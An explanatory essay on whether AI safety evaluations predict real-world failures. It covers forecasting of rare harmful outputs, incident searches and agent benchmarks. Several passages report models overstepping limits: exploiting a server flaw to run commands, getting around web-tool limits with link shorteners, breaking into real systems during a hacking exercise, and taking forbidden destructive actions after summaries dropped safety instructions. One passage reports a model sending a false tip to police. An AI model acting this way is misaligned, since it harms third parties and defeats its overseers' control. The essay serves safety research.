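OpenAI doesn't expect deployment simulation to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure might be far rarer than that and still happen regularly in a service that handles billions of messages.

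In 2025, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* proposed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. For each test query, the researchers work out the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, in some cases by generating many answers to the same query. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add more queries. The growth follows a power law, so they extend the curve to the number of queries expected in real use.

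The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous information. They extrapolated from a small set of queries, for example 900, to a much larger one, for example 90,000, and then measured the risk in the larger set. Of the forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The researchers did not compare the forecasts with live traffic, so the result is good evidence that the curve continues as a test gets bigger, but not that real users ask the same kinds of question as testers.

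A factor of ten in either direction is also a wide margin. If the forecast is one harmful answer in 10 million, the measured risk could be anywhere from one in a million to one in 100 million, and 14% of the forecasts missed by even more. Forecasts this imprecise may be good enough to decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to compare two models whose risks differ by a factor of two or three.

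In a second experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. Forecasts of the worst-case probability had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. This experiment is weaker evidence about agents because the models only chose actions and did not carry them out with real tools.

### Tests that reached real people

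Some failures have already happened in real use, so reviewers don't need to judge whether they could. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

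In one of these cases, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos Preview then found a script on the university's server that would return any file, read the script's own code, identified a flaw in it and used that flaw to run its calculations there. A simulated tool would probably have returned only the error, because few testers would think to invent a second, badly written script on the same server. If a tester had invented one, many reviewers might have called the scenario contrived.

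In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It submitted a tip claiming to remember someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so the tip never reached the police department's crime centre. On a simulated website, the outcome would have depended on whether the tester had thought to include a spam filter.

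The event clearly happened, but people could disagree about how much of the fault lies with the model and how much with its instructions, as they could with the simulated user who ordered an agent to delete old files. The instructions banned logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

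These cases are also difficult to turn into a rate. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report on the disclosure, notes that Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, which brings out rare behaviour. A person who gives an agent the same kind of task once is much less likely to see it. An estimate would need both the number of runs in which a model met such an obstacle and the number in which it went around one.

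The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate applies to hacking exercises run without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, and few users will ever be in that position.

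### Searching for incidents

Incident searches can also miss failures. Anthropic's July search found the break-ins at three organisations but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The company discovered those runs in August while collecting records to share with METR, which evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

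Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is useful evidence that the method catches severe incidents, but four cases are too few to show that it catches nearly all of them. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking for misconduct by Claude models, and it might share their blind spots.

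In the four break-ins, the models' instructions described a simulation, but the systems they attacked were unintentionally real. These cases prove that the actions were technically possible and did real damage. They are weaker evidence of what the models would have done if they had known from the start that the targets were real.

Organisations affected by an agent's actions may not learn of them for some time. The Philadelphia tip dates from 18 July, but Anthropic found it on 28 September and the police department heard about it on 8 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials responded to the October disclosure by saying AI companies must now notify affected parties. If companies comply, researchers may eventually have a fuller record to compare with their tests.

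### Agent benchmarks and incident data

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks and conclude that none of the results have been validated against data on real incidents. Only one of the benchmarks tests agents in a live environment. Li and colleagues also propose eight things that every new benchmark should report, including its threat model, its confidence intervals and how its developers checked any automatic judge. A comparison with real incidents isn't among them, which seems surprising given the survey's conclusion.

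Incidents can also reveal failures that the benchmarks leave out. When an agent's record of a long task becomes too big for the model to read at once, the software summarises it, and the summary may drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". According to the survey, this has already led agents to take destructive actions that their users had forbidden, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for it. Many agents could be exposed, because the failure involves no attacker and any agent that works for long enough will have its record summarised.

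A tester could simulate this situation fairly easily by giving an agent a long task with a safety instruction near the beginning and counting how often the agent still follows it after its context is summarized. Checking that rate against real use would be harder, because the tester would need to know which model was involved in each real incident and how many sessions with that model had gone through a summary without trouble. Neither is known for the matplotlib case. Anthropic's disclosures identify most of the models, but the incidents took place mostly in the company's own evaluations, where the mix of tasks is very different from its customers'.
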